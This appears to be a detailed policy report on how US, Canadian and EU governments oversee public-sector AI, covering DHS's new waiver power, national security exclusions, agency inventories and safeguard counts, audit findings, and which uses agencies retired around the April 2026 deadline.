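The Department of Homeland Security has given its Chief AI Officer a much broader power. A new provision in the department's directive on AI use lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The revised directive took effect in September 2026, and the department released it in early October without an announcement. It otherwise resembles the previous version, which the department's under secretary for management signed in the last days of the Biden administration, according to FedScoop.

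One prohibition covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". This matters because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would allow it to monitor a million people.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can lift a prohibition indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress or the public. The directive requires a waiver to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks this still leaves "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", because any competent officer could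 write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

The limit should have some effect on high-impact AI because M-25-21 is a government-wide policy. The officer shouldn't be able to waive a minimum practice without meeting one of OMB's two grounds, reporting the waiver to OMB and publishing a summary. Bowman's point about notice is therefore too broad for those safeguards, but it is a strong objection when applied to the prohibitions. M-25-21 doesn't list banned uses or set a test for lifting a ban that a department adopted on its own. The officer would still have to obey the Constitution and the privacy statutes, but those already applied before the department wrote its directive, and the directive's prohibition was supposed to add to them.

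The department doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it wanted the provision. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI is subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that ICE would check any AI used under the surveillance contract against the directive. The spokesperson's statement doesn't address the waiver, and a use could comply with the directive because the officer had waived the relevant part of it.

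A department with emergency duties might reasonably want some flexibility. Officers searching for a kidnapped child, for example, might need a tool that the directive bans for ordinary work. A 30-day waiver, with a copy sent to the privacy office, would be enough.

### Intelligence and national security systems

M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI used as a component of a national security system. The statutory definition includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not routine business systems such as payroll. OMB also excuses the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices but encourages them to follow the practices anyway. Unlike waivers, these exclusions require no risk assessment, signature or recertification.

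The Defense Department as a whole isn't excluded. If it uses AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, the minimum practices can apply. But the department doesn't have to list its individual AI uses in an inventory, so outsiders can't easily check.

National security systems had separate rules. The framework accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact ones and set minimum practices, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

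EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. President Trump did order one, or something close to one, giving officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that would be as consistent as appropriate with rules such as M-25-21. But he rescinded the old framework immediately, so agencies had to rely on their own internal policies until the new policy was issued.

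The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade AI that US forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. This clause followed a dispute earlier in the year, when the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI developer Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government's wish to be the only party able to withdraw a system is understandable in wartime, but the clause removes a check that a supplier might otherwise provide.

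For weapons, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, summarizes one requirement as the ability of humans to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. The 2023 text also requires the weapon's controls to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. This is more concrete than M-25-21's "fail-safe" because it specifies who must be able to turn the functions off.

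President Trump ordered an update of this directive by the same September date. The department doesn't appear to have published one, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, expressing concern about a rapid rewrite and asking how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

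The weapons directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive, in cases of urgent military need, the special review that senior officials must otherwise give certain autonomous weapons, but not the legal review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA database, would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers under the directive.

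### Exceptions and transitions in Canada and the European Union

The 2023 text of Canada's Directive has no counterpart to the US waiver. A department that can't meet a requirement would presumably have to ask the Treasury Board, which made the rule. The Directive's exceptions are part of its scope, and the exception for older systems that departments haven't significantly modified has no end date. A US agency could not rely on a system's age in this way, because M-25-21 covers both existing and new AI.

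The Treasury Board also gave departments a year to make existing systems comply with the 2023 amendments.

The European Union has postponed its duties for everyone. Under the amendments that the Council adopted in June 2026, the rules for high-risk AI apply on these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as deciding on benefits, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
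| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, a public authority that uses a high-risk benefits system has no duty under the AI Act to assign trained overseers or to suspend the system when it appears dangerous. Data-protection law and national administrative law still apply. Public authorities have longer to comply for systems already in use when the rules start. The Act as passed in 2024 gave them and their suppliers until 2 August 2030, unless significant changes to a system's design brought it under the rules sooner. An authority that buys a scoring tool in November 2027 might therefore use it for more than two and a half years without the required stop control.

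The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national regulator can also authorize a high-risk system for a limited period before it has completed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using such a system and request authorization during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the system's outputs.

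## Checking whether agencies comply

In the United States and Canada, agencies mostly check themselves. The team that runs a system assesses it, a colleague or an invited expert reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes part of the result. A central office then reads some of this paperwork. Independent auditors examine far fewer systems. In the United States, these auditors include the inspectors general, who are attached to individual agencies but also report to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

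| Check | Who does it | What they look at | Independent of the agency? | What they can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US internal review | A colleague outside the development team | Impact assessment and test results | No | Object before launch |
| US central review | OMB | Inventories, plans and waiver reports | Yes, but in the same administration | Ask for records and press the agency to comply |
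| US inspector general | Auditors attached to the agency | Records, systems and interviews with staff | Largely | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| GAO | Congress's auditors | Much the same, sometimes across many agencies | Yes | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Canadian peer review | Experts whom the department picks | Impact assessment, documents and, where possible, the model | Partly | Recommend changes before launch |
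| Canadian central review | Treasury Board and its Secretariat | Assessments and departments' reports | Yes, but in the same government | Anything from training to limits on a department's authority |
| EU AI Act | A national regulator | Documents and, if necessary, the system | Yes | Order a correction or a stop |

### One fraud tool's paperwork

The US fraud tool described earlier holds the payment on any claim that scores above 90. If the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact, M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before launch. In it, the team describes the tool's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, likely effects on claimants and costs, and sets a schedule for reassessment. A good assessment would estimate how many honest claimants will wait four weeks for their money because of a false alarm.

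Someone in the agency who didn't work directly on developing the tool then reviews it. This reviewer might notice that the team tested the model on claims from two cities but plans to use it nationally. However, the reviewer has the same employer as the team and may be under pressure to meet the same launch date. Some agencies answered "CAIO Review" in their inventories, presumably meaning that the Chief AI Officer had done the independent review. That officer is senior enough to insist on changes, but must also promote AI in the agency.

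Next, an official signs the assessment to accept the remaining risk. If the tool later holds up thousands of valid payments, investigators can ask that official why the agency launched it, though the signature doesn't make the tool safer.

The agency then adds the tool to its AI inventory. OMB asks about the tool's purpose, outputs, data and supplier, and whether it has a security authorization. Because the tool is deployed and high-impact, the agency must also answer nine questions about risk management. Seven are multiple choice, and the agency can answer only one, about the tool's potential impacts, in its own words.

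Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. They may withhold details that the law protects, but not to "prevent embarrassment". OMB said it would work with agencies to review the submissions against the required data fields. This can catch a blank answer more easily than a false one. OMB can also ask an agency for the records behind an entry. The public usually can't see those records, because M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments.

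### What the fail-safe answers show

One of the multiple-choice questions is whether the AI has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". A "yes" means someone in the agency said so on the record, and an inspector general can later ask to see the fail-safe. But the answer doesn't show what the fail-safe is, who can trigger it or whether anyone has tried it.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's own file, sorts agencies' varied answers into a few categories. These are its counts for some of the safeguards, covering all 445 high-impact uses:

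| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported a working fail-safe for only 8% of their 445 high-impact uses, but uses for which they left the question blank may also have one. OMB required an answer only for deployed uses, and the 445 include uses at every stage. Agencies also updated their entries around the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. AI Analytics rebuilt its register in August 2026 from the consolidated 2025 inventory, which may not include all those updates.

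The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 uses, so how it fills in the form can change the government-wide figures a lot.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, so projects still in development don't account for all the gaps. The 85% includes any use with even one missing answer, so it doesn't show how many agencies skipped the fail-safe question. Brookings published the figure, which describes the 2025 inventories, on 15 April 2026, less than two weeks after the deadline. Brookings also warns that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

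If the 81 "in progress" answers describe deployed systems, they are more worrying than the blanks. After the April 2026 deadline, OMB should have asked the agencies why they were still using those systems and whether they had waivers. OMB doesn't appear to have published any account of doing so.

### Plans that repeat the rules

Agencies also have to publish plans explaining how they will comply. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, reviewed the first round for the privacy group EPIC and found plans from 31 of 50 agencies. Some of the others may not have used AI, but OMB had told such agencies to publish a statement saying so.

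Many of the plans Tobin-Miyaji read repeated OMB's requirements without explaining how the agency would meet them. The Department of Energy wrote that a working group would "facilitate the implementation" of the minimum practices, but didn't say what would happen to a system that failed to comply. Other agencies referred readers to internal policies that the public couldn't see. She did welcome the fact that many agencies had adopted a common risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body.

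Her example from the Social Security Administration shows that a compliance plan can omit a tool with reported problems. The agency uses Insight to alert staff to possible problems in decisions on disability claims. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20% of the staff who used Insight reported problems with the accuracy of its alerts, but the agency's compliance plan didn't mention the tool.

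In the second round, due by 30 September 2025, reporters could find only about 20 plans, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, they found neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time. One of these nine agencies mentioned the government shutdown in its reply, another said it would publish later, and a third did both.

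Some of the new plans were more specific. The Department of Labor described a form on which staff record how a system meets each practice, and said it reviews the form on an ongoing basis. The Department of Transportation has a committee that advises its AI chief on a system's effects on rights and safety, and a database that tracks waivers and plans for reducing risk. An auditor could ask to see these records. FedScoop noted that the Department of Agriculture had published a strategy but no compliance plan, and the department's inspector general reported what was missing the following spring.

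### What US auditors have tested

Auditors at the Department of Agriculture checked whether its AI systems had an authorization to operate, the security approval that an agency can withdraw to shut a system down. According to ExecutiveGov, 73 of 82 AI uses had no such authorization, so the department could not shut them down by withdrawing it.

The USDA had also missed the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices (FedManager, *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*). It had appointed a Chief AI Officer but hadn't updated its policies (Government Executive, 2026). Its inspector general attributes the gaps to a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls" (USDA OIG, 2026).

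The auditors also criticized the department for relying on staff to report their own AI uses once a year, which they said could create "a false sense of security". The department's counts support this criticism, since it reported 80-odd uses to the auditors but the 2025 inventory lists 162. The auditors probably worked from an earlier list, but a department whose list can double in a year needs more than an annual questionnaire to keep track. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* recommends introducing department-wide controls to make sure that staff assess whether AI uses are high-impact.

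At Veterans Affairs, the inspector general examined chat tools that staff use in patient care. In passages FedScoop quotes, the auditors wrote that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had "influenced oversight decisions". They were concerned that, because of this attitude, leaders didn't acknowledge the "high-impact use" of the tools and managed risks less strictly than M-25-21 requires. However, the department had cut oversight in line with the same memo.

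An agency's inventory contains its own view of whether a tool is high-impact. As this finding shows, an outside auditor such as an inspector general can reach a different view by interviewing the people in charge and looking at how clinicians use the tool.

An earlier, milder report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for appointing an AI chief and setting up working groups, but listed 20 areas where it needed to improve, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

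GAO has mainly checked agencies' inventories. In a government-wide review in December 2023, it told fifteen agencies to correct or complete theirs, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*. Some of the listed projects didn't involve AI. Another twelve recommendations concerned agencies that hadn't met basic duties, such as planning how to update their inventories each year. Most agencies accepted GAO's advice, but one did not. GAO still lists a disagreement with OMB over one of its recommendations.

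More recently, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI in the Internal Revenue Service's internal inventory. The public list omitted 65 of these, more than half, because the agency didn't have to report uses that were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 through 2024, and its first appeared in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. That inventory listed seven uses, all in early development. But the agency had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programs since 2021 and later ended it, FedScoop reports. It also had an internal list from 2024 with 21 uses. Agencies are supposed to keep a discontinued use in their inventories for one more year, but the fraud tool probably never appeared in a public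 inventory.

Inspectors general and GAO can embarrass an agency and give Congress a reason to act, but they can't order the agency to switch off a system. Inspectors general are also less secure than GAO. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including those at Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, though the critical reports from those two offices suggest that they have kept some independence.

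These audits mainly found missing approvals, incomplete lists and weak policies. Such gaps are good evidence that an agency lacks control of its systems, but filling them wouldn't prove that an examiner can overrule a score or that an office can manage without one. To confirm that, an auditor would have to watch staff try to do both.

### Canada's published assessments and peer reviews

Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments, which give outsiders more to read than US inventory entries do. But Bitar and colleagues found only five published since the Directive took effect in 2019. They said this was because the Directive didn't apply to older systems, departments were busy with the pandemic, and some institutions might not have known about the rules. By August 2024 the number had grown to 22, according to World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group.

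These counts are hard to compare with the number of systems. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reports that an independent register lists 303 uses of AI by government bodies in Canada. A study found published government assessments for only 4% of them, or about 12. That 4% isn't a compliance rate, because the register probably includes tools outside the Directive, such as software that no official uses to make a decision.

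The federal government's AI register, published in November 2025, contains 409 systems. Of these, 44% were in development and didn't yet need a published assessment, and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Even if all 22 assessments were for systems in production, they would cover only about one in seven of them. Some of the other production systems are translation or search tools that the Directive doesn't cover, and others predate it. The register wasn't designed to show which systems the Directive covers, so nobody outside government can say how many lack a required assessment.

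A department must also arrange a peer review before launching a system at Level II or above. A Level II or III system needs at least one reviewer, and a Level IV system needs at least two, who write independent reports. Reviewers may come from a university, another government body, a civil society group or a private firm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that they have at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work.

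The department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and decides whether their conflicts of interest matter. The Secretariat recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, since each might be lenient with the other. A reviewer who hopes for more contracts has a similar reason to be lenient. Reviewers must declare payment as a possible conflict, but banning payment would leave few qualified people willing to spend weeks on a review.

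At Levels III and IV, the Secretariat suggests giving reviewers the department's continuity strategies and contingency plans. This is probably an outsider's best chance to ask how the office would manage without the system. But reviewers may assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and the guide does not call for them to watch a rehearsal, so they could approve a sensible plan that the office has never tried.

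Peer reviewers can't block a launch. The assistant deputy minister in charge considers their report, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary, but it doesn't have to publish its reply. A department that ignores a serious warning takes some risk, because a journalist or a claimant's lawyer can find the warning later.

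By 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted a stronger check. In the slides for its fourth review, it proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. At least part of this proposal probably survived, since the Government of Canada's October 2025 instructions for the impact questionnaire cite a second reporting clause that wasn't in the 2023 text. Like the US signature, the proposal would make one official answerable for the department's claims without requiring anyone to test them.

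No government-wide audit of compliance with the Directive appears to be public. The Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, could carry one out. Departments must already keep the right to have outsiders inspect proprietary software for an audit.

### What the Canadian AI register omits

The register was the government's first list of AI across departments. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025), Treasury Board president Shafqat Ali called it an important step in building public trust. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries to see how well they would let the public hold departments to account.

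The descriptions were sorted by what they revealed about the software, the office around it and the judgment of the people using it. The entries were informative about technical abilities and expected time savings, but they rarely covered how staff learn to use a system, what errors it makes or how much freedom officials have to disagree with it. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so these omissions matter for most of the list.

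One example is Fuzzy Search, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or must search. According to the entry for another border tool, Security Screening Automation, people make the final decisions, but this is no better evidence that an override works than a ticked box in Washington.

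They also couldn't find Chinook, a widely criticized tool for processing visa and permit applications, under that name. The immigration department may have left it out or described it differently. Part of the problem may be that the Directive covers software that follows fixed rules, which has no obvious place in a register of "AI". A system could therefore need an impact assessment without belonging in the register.

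Das and colleagues argue that such a register risks turning accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see the systems but can't challenge them. Their evidence supports the second part better than the first. They analysed what departments wrote rather than what officials do, so an entry that doesn't mention officers' discretion doesn't show that they lack it. According to the OECD, the government built the first version from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so some omissions probably reflect those sources rather than a wish to hide anything.

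Several of the gaps would be easy to close. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests linking each entry to any published impact assessment and considering a field for whether and when a person oversees the system. A field for the impact level would also let readers see at once which systems need a human decision. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. It asked the public for suggestions between January and March.

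### Penalties and the courts

On paper, the Treasury Board has strong sanctions, since the government's general compliance framework ranges from training and persuasion to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. But Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat hadn't taken any disciplinary action under the Directive. This is weak evidence that departments were complying, because with only five published assessments, the Secretariat had little information for judging compliance. Another possible explanation is that persuasion works better than punishment while departments are still learning the rules, but this is less convincing after seven years.

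OMB cannot fine agencies under M-25-21. It can question them, and its control over budget requests gives it some leverage. But it has to know about a problem first, and it learns about most problems from the agencies.

Neither government gave the public a right to enforce these rules in court, so a claimant has to challenge the decision itself. In the United States, the claimant usually appeals within the program and then asks a federal court to review the final refusal. The claimant might argue that the agency acted arbitrarily by relying on a score it couldn't explain, or that it denied them a fair chance to answer the evidence. Missing safeguards can help the claimant, because an agency will struggle to defend its reliance on a tool it never tested.

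Canadian claimants can ask a court to decide whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. They are also more likely to know that software played a part. At Level II and above, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text requires a plain-language notice wherever people apply for the service, while M-25-21 requires no such notice. The Canadian text also requires an explanation of any refusal at these levels.

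In both countries, a successful claimant usually gets a new decision. The court won't normally order the agency to add an override or rehearse a shutdown, so the next claimant may face the same software.

### How European supervision differs

Under the EU's AI Act, national regulators supervise compliance. They can demand documents from suppliers and users, test a high-risk system if the documents aren't enough, and order it corrected or taken out of use. A city that keeps running a faulty benefits tool would therefore answer to a regulator that doesn't share its budget or deadlines. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions.

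Anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator. The regulator must take complaints into account but doesn't have to settle each one. People affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of the system's role. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see.

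These powers are stronger than OMB's or the Treasury Board's, but regulators can't yet use them to enforce the duties on high-risk benefit systems, which don't apply until December 2027. Each country decides how far its regulator may fine public bodies. A regulator that can't fine a ministry can still order it to stop using a system, which probably helps claimants more than a fine that moves money from one public account to another.

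The General Data Protection Regulation gives people more recourse than the North American rules do. Someone who thinks a public body has misused personal data in an automated decision can complain to the data-protection authority, go to court and seek compensation. These remedies are available only where the regulation applies, and its special limits on automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

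### Evidence of a working override and a rehearsed shutdown

An agency could test its shutdown procedure in a day. Managers would switch off the scores in one benefits office on a quiet day and have examiners decide that day's claims by hand. Someone would count the finished claims and check whether any scores still reached the fraud team or the mailing program. The first attempt would probably go badly, and it is better to learn that in a planned test than during a real failure.

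An auditor who wanted to know whether the override and the shutdown work could ask for:

- a log of overrides, with the reasons and the time officials spent on each case
- an estimate of the software's error rate, from cases that examiners decided without seeing its output
- the share of deliberately wrong test outputs that officials corrected
- the name of the person who can stop the system, with a deputy for holidays
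- a dated report of a rehearsal, with the time the stop took and the number of cases staff decided by hand
- a second rehearsal showing that the agency fixed what went wrong in the first

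## What US agencies stopped using under the federal memos

No US agency appears to have publicly named a system that it stopped using for lack of the minimum practices. A few agencies said in general terms that they had dropped non-compliant AI, and others ended particular uses without giving a reason. The broadest withdrawal of 2026, the removal of the AI developer Anthropic's products, followed a presidential order that was not based on either memo.

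A reported withdrawal is evidence of the rules' effectiveness only if the agency actually stopped using the system because it lacked safeguards. The source also matters, because a spokesperson's general statement is harder to check than an inventory entry about a particular tool.

### The deadline of December 2024

M-24-10 required agencies to stop using non-compliant AI from December 2024. According to Tobin-Miyaji, they also had to bring their supplier contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI into line with the memo by 1 December or terminate them.

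No agency seems to have reported ending a system or a contract for this reason. Few had to consider doing so, because OMB had granted extensions for 206 of the 227 flagged uses in the December count. The other 21 may all have had their safeguards in place. OMB rescinded the memo before the later deadline for the extended uses.

An agency might also have dropped a troublesome system earlier in 2024 to avoid the work of complying. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) told agencies to mark retired uses as no longer in use instead of deleting them, so a system the agency had already listed should still appear in its inventory. A system it had never listed could have been dropped without leaving a record.

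### What agencies reported in April 2026

The table sorts what FedScoop learned from agencies' answers and inventories around the M-25-21 deadline of 3 April 2026.

| Outcome | Agency and use | Did use end? | Was non-compliance the reason? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or paused | Labor: any non-compliant use, none named | Yes, if there were any | Yes | Spokesperson |
| Stopped or paused | NASA: non-compliant uses "removed", none named | Unclear | Yes | Spokesperson |
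| Moved to an earlier stage or retired | Veterans Affairs: four high-impact uses | Probably | Not stated | Inventory |
| Moved to an earlier stage or retired | State: one high-impact pilot | Yes, but a spokesperson said no use was decommissioned | Not stated | Inventory |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | Energy: two uses; Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): one | No sign of it | – | Inventories |
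| Still listed with unfinished safeguards | EPA: one use; NASA: one; State: two | No | – | Inventories |
| None terminated | General Services Administration (GSA) | No | – | Spokesperson |
| No public update at the time | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Unknown | – | – |

The Department of Labor made the clearest claim. Its spokesperson said that any use that fell short of federal standards "has been paused or discontinued". That would be true even if every use had met the standards and Labor had stopped none. Labor's previous inventory gave no risk levels, and the new one lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether Labor stopped any high-impact uses.

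NASA's answer is harder to interpret because "removed" could mean that staff stopped using the tools or only that NASA took them off the list. The spokesperson also said NASA's one remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory entry showed that NASA hadn't completed an independent review of that use and was still developing monitoring for it.

The four uses at Veterans Affairs are probably the most likely to have been withdrawn because of the memo. The department completed all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others out of deployment around the same time but didn't say why. Those tools may not have been ready, in which case the department was right to withdraw them. But the change also exempted them from the safeguards, so the department could equally have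 made it to avoid the paperwork.

A State Department spokesperson said that the department had decommissioned nothing, but its April inventory lists a high-impact use that had been a pilot earlier in the year as retired. Perhaps the spokesperson didn't count the end of a trial as decommissioning, which would be reasonable if the trial had ended as planned.

The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They were the department's only deployed high-impact uses, so the change left it with nothing to bring into compliance. The new label may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision. Still, the department changed the label just when keeping the old one would have become burdensome, and it didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

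EPA relabelled a records-management system and kept a high-impact use in operation that hadn't met all the requirements. M-25-21 required the agency to discontinue that use unless it had a waiver. EPA instead said it was "coordinating across internal offices" and would take any corrective action needed. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* lists a further revision on 4 May, so the agency may have come into compliance soon afterwards.

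GSA, which buys goods and services for the rest of government, said it had not had to terminate anything for non-compliance. Its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk, so outsiders can't tell which ones the deadline applied to. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had listed no high-impact uses and so had nothing to stop. The SBA may have listed none partly because it classified its uses poorly. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported in September that the agency's inspector general wanted it to classify high-impact uses better.

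### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security posted its revised inventory in July, about three months after the deadline. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for over 50 days by April, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline people had long known about.

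FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the July list with the January one. These are the entries that bear on whether a use ended:

| Use | Purpose | Change by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, ICE) | Scores how likely a person is to abscond during an immigration case | Retired |
| Résumé screener (ICE) | Scores job applicants | Retired |
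| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | Detects people in distress in the water | Retired |
| Coding tool (Customs and Border Protection) | Helps to develop software | Retired |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Reads and analyses licence plates | Moved from deployment to pilot |
| AskTSA (Transportation Security Administration) | Sorts and summarizes customers' questions for staff | Entry deleted |

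The department had classed the first three as high-impact. FedScoop reports no official reason for any of the changes in the table.

The most significant tool to be retired was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 on people who live in the community while their immigration cases proceed. It rated their risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. The minimum practices exist for tools like this, because a wrong score might affect someone's liberty. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. That is plausible, but ICE might also have dropped it because it couldn't complete the safeguards or had found a replacement. ICE doesn't appear to have announced a review of decisions that relied on old scores.

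The résumé screener lasted about six months at most. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score applicants, and ICE began using it in January 2026 before finishing its testing, impact assessment, independent review or monitoring plan, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE could therefore plausibly have retired it for non-compliance, but embarrassment is also a credible reason. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool at ICE sent recruits to offices without training, although it isn't clear that this was the same tool.

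ICE moved the licence-plate tool, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had been "in-progress". A pilot can run without the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, so the change could have let ICE avoid the deadline without switching anything off, and may have made no difference to drivers.

Another entry suggests that the stage an agency lists isn't always reliable. In January the department listed an ICE translation tool as not yet deployed. In July it gave the tool's start date as June 2025, which means officers had already been using it for about seven months by January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for its detail but objected that the public had learned of the tool a year late. If an agency can list a live system as "pre-deployment", the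 moves at Veterans Affairs are weaker evidence that anyone stopped using the tools.

The department also lowered the classification of some uses. It gave no explanation for reclassifying Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, and it deleted that tool's completed safeguard answers. It also reclassified the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to search visa applicants' data, explaining that the output wasn't a principal basis for any decision. But the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool, became high-impact. It went live on 11 June with most of its safeguard information filled in, although the department marked an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman thought it needed one, because a wrong result could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

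There seems to be no comparable public account of what the other late agencies (Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation) changed after April. No agency appears to have published a 2026 inventory yet. The 2025 inventories began coming out in January 2026, so the next ones may not appear until early 2027.

### Mobile Fortify after the deadline

Immigration agents use the app Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the field. It compares their faces or fingerprints with government records to help agents confirm who they are. ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using it in May 2025. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed ICE's version as deployed and high-impact, so the minimum practices applied.

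In January 2026, according to FedScoop, ICE was still working on the app's impact assessment and hadn't finished its plan for monitoring harm to privacy and civil liberties. The app had no fail-safe and no way for people to contest a result. The agency had about nine weeks left to put these in place, obtain a waiver or stop using the app.

Mobile Fortify was still in use when FedScoop wrote about the deadline in April, and the department had published no update on the app's safeguards. The app is not among the four uses listed as retired in the July inventory. By then the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard answers for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop doesn't report what it entered for Mobile Fortify.

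ICE therefore probably used the app through the deadline. This wouldn't have broken the memo's rules if the agency had finished the safeguards in February and March. But a useful appeal process for face matches on the street is hard to set up in nine weeks, because a misidentified person needs to contest the match before agents act on it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the public doesn't know what happened with the department's high-impact uses in general between April and July.

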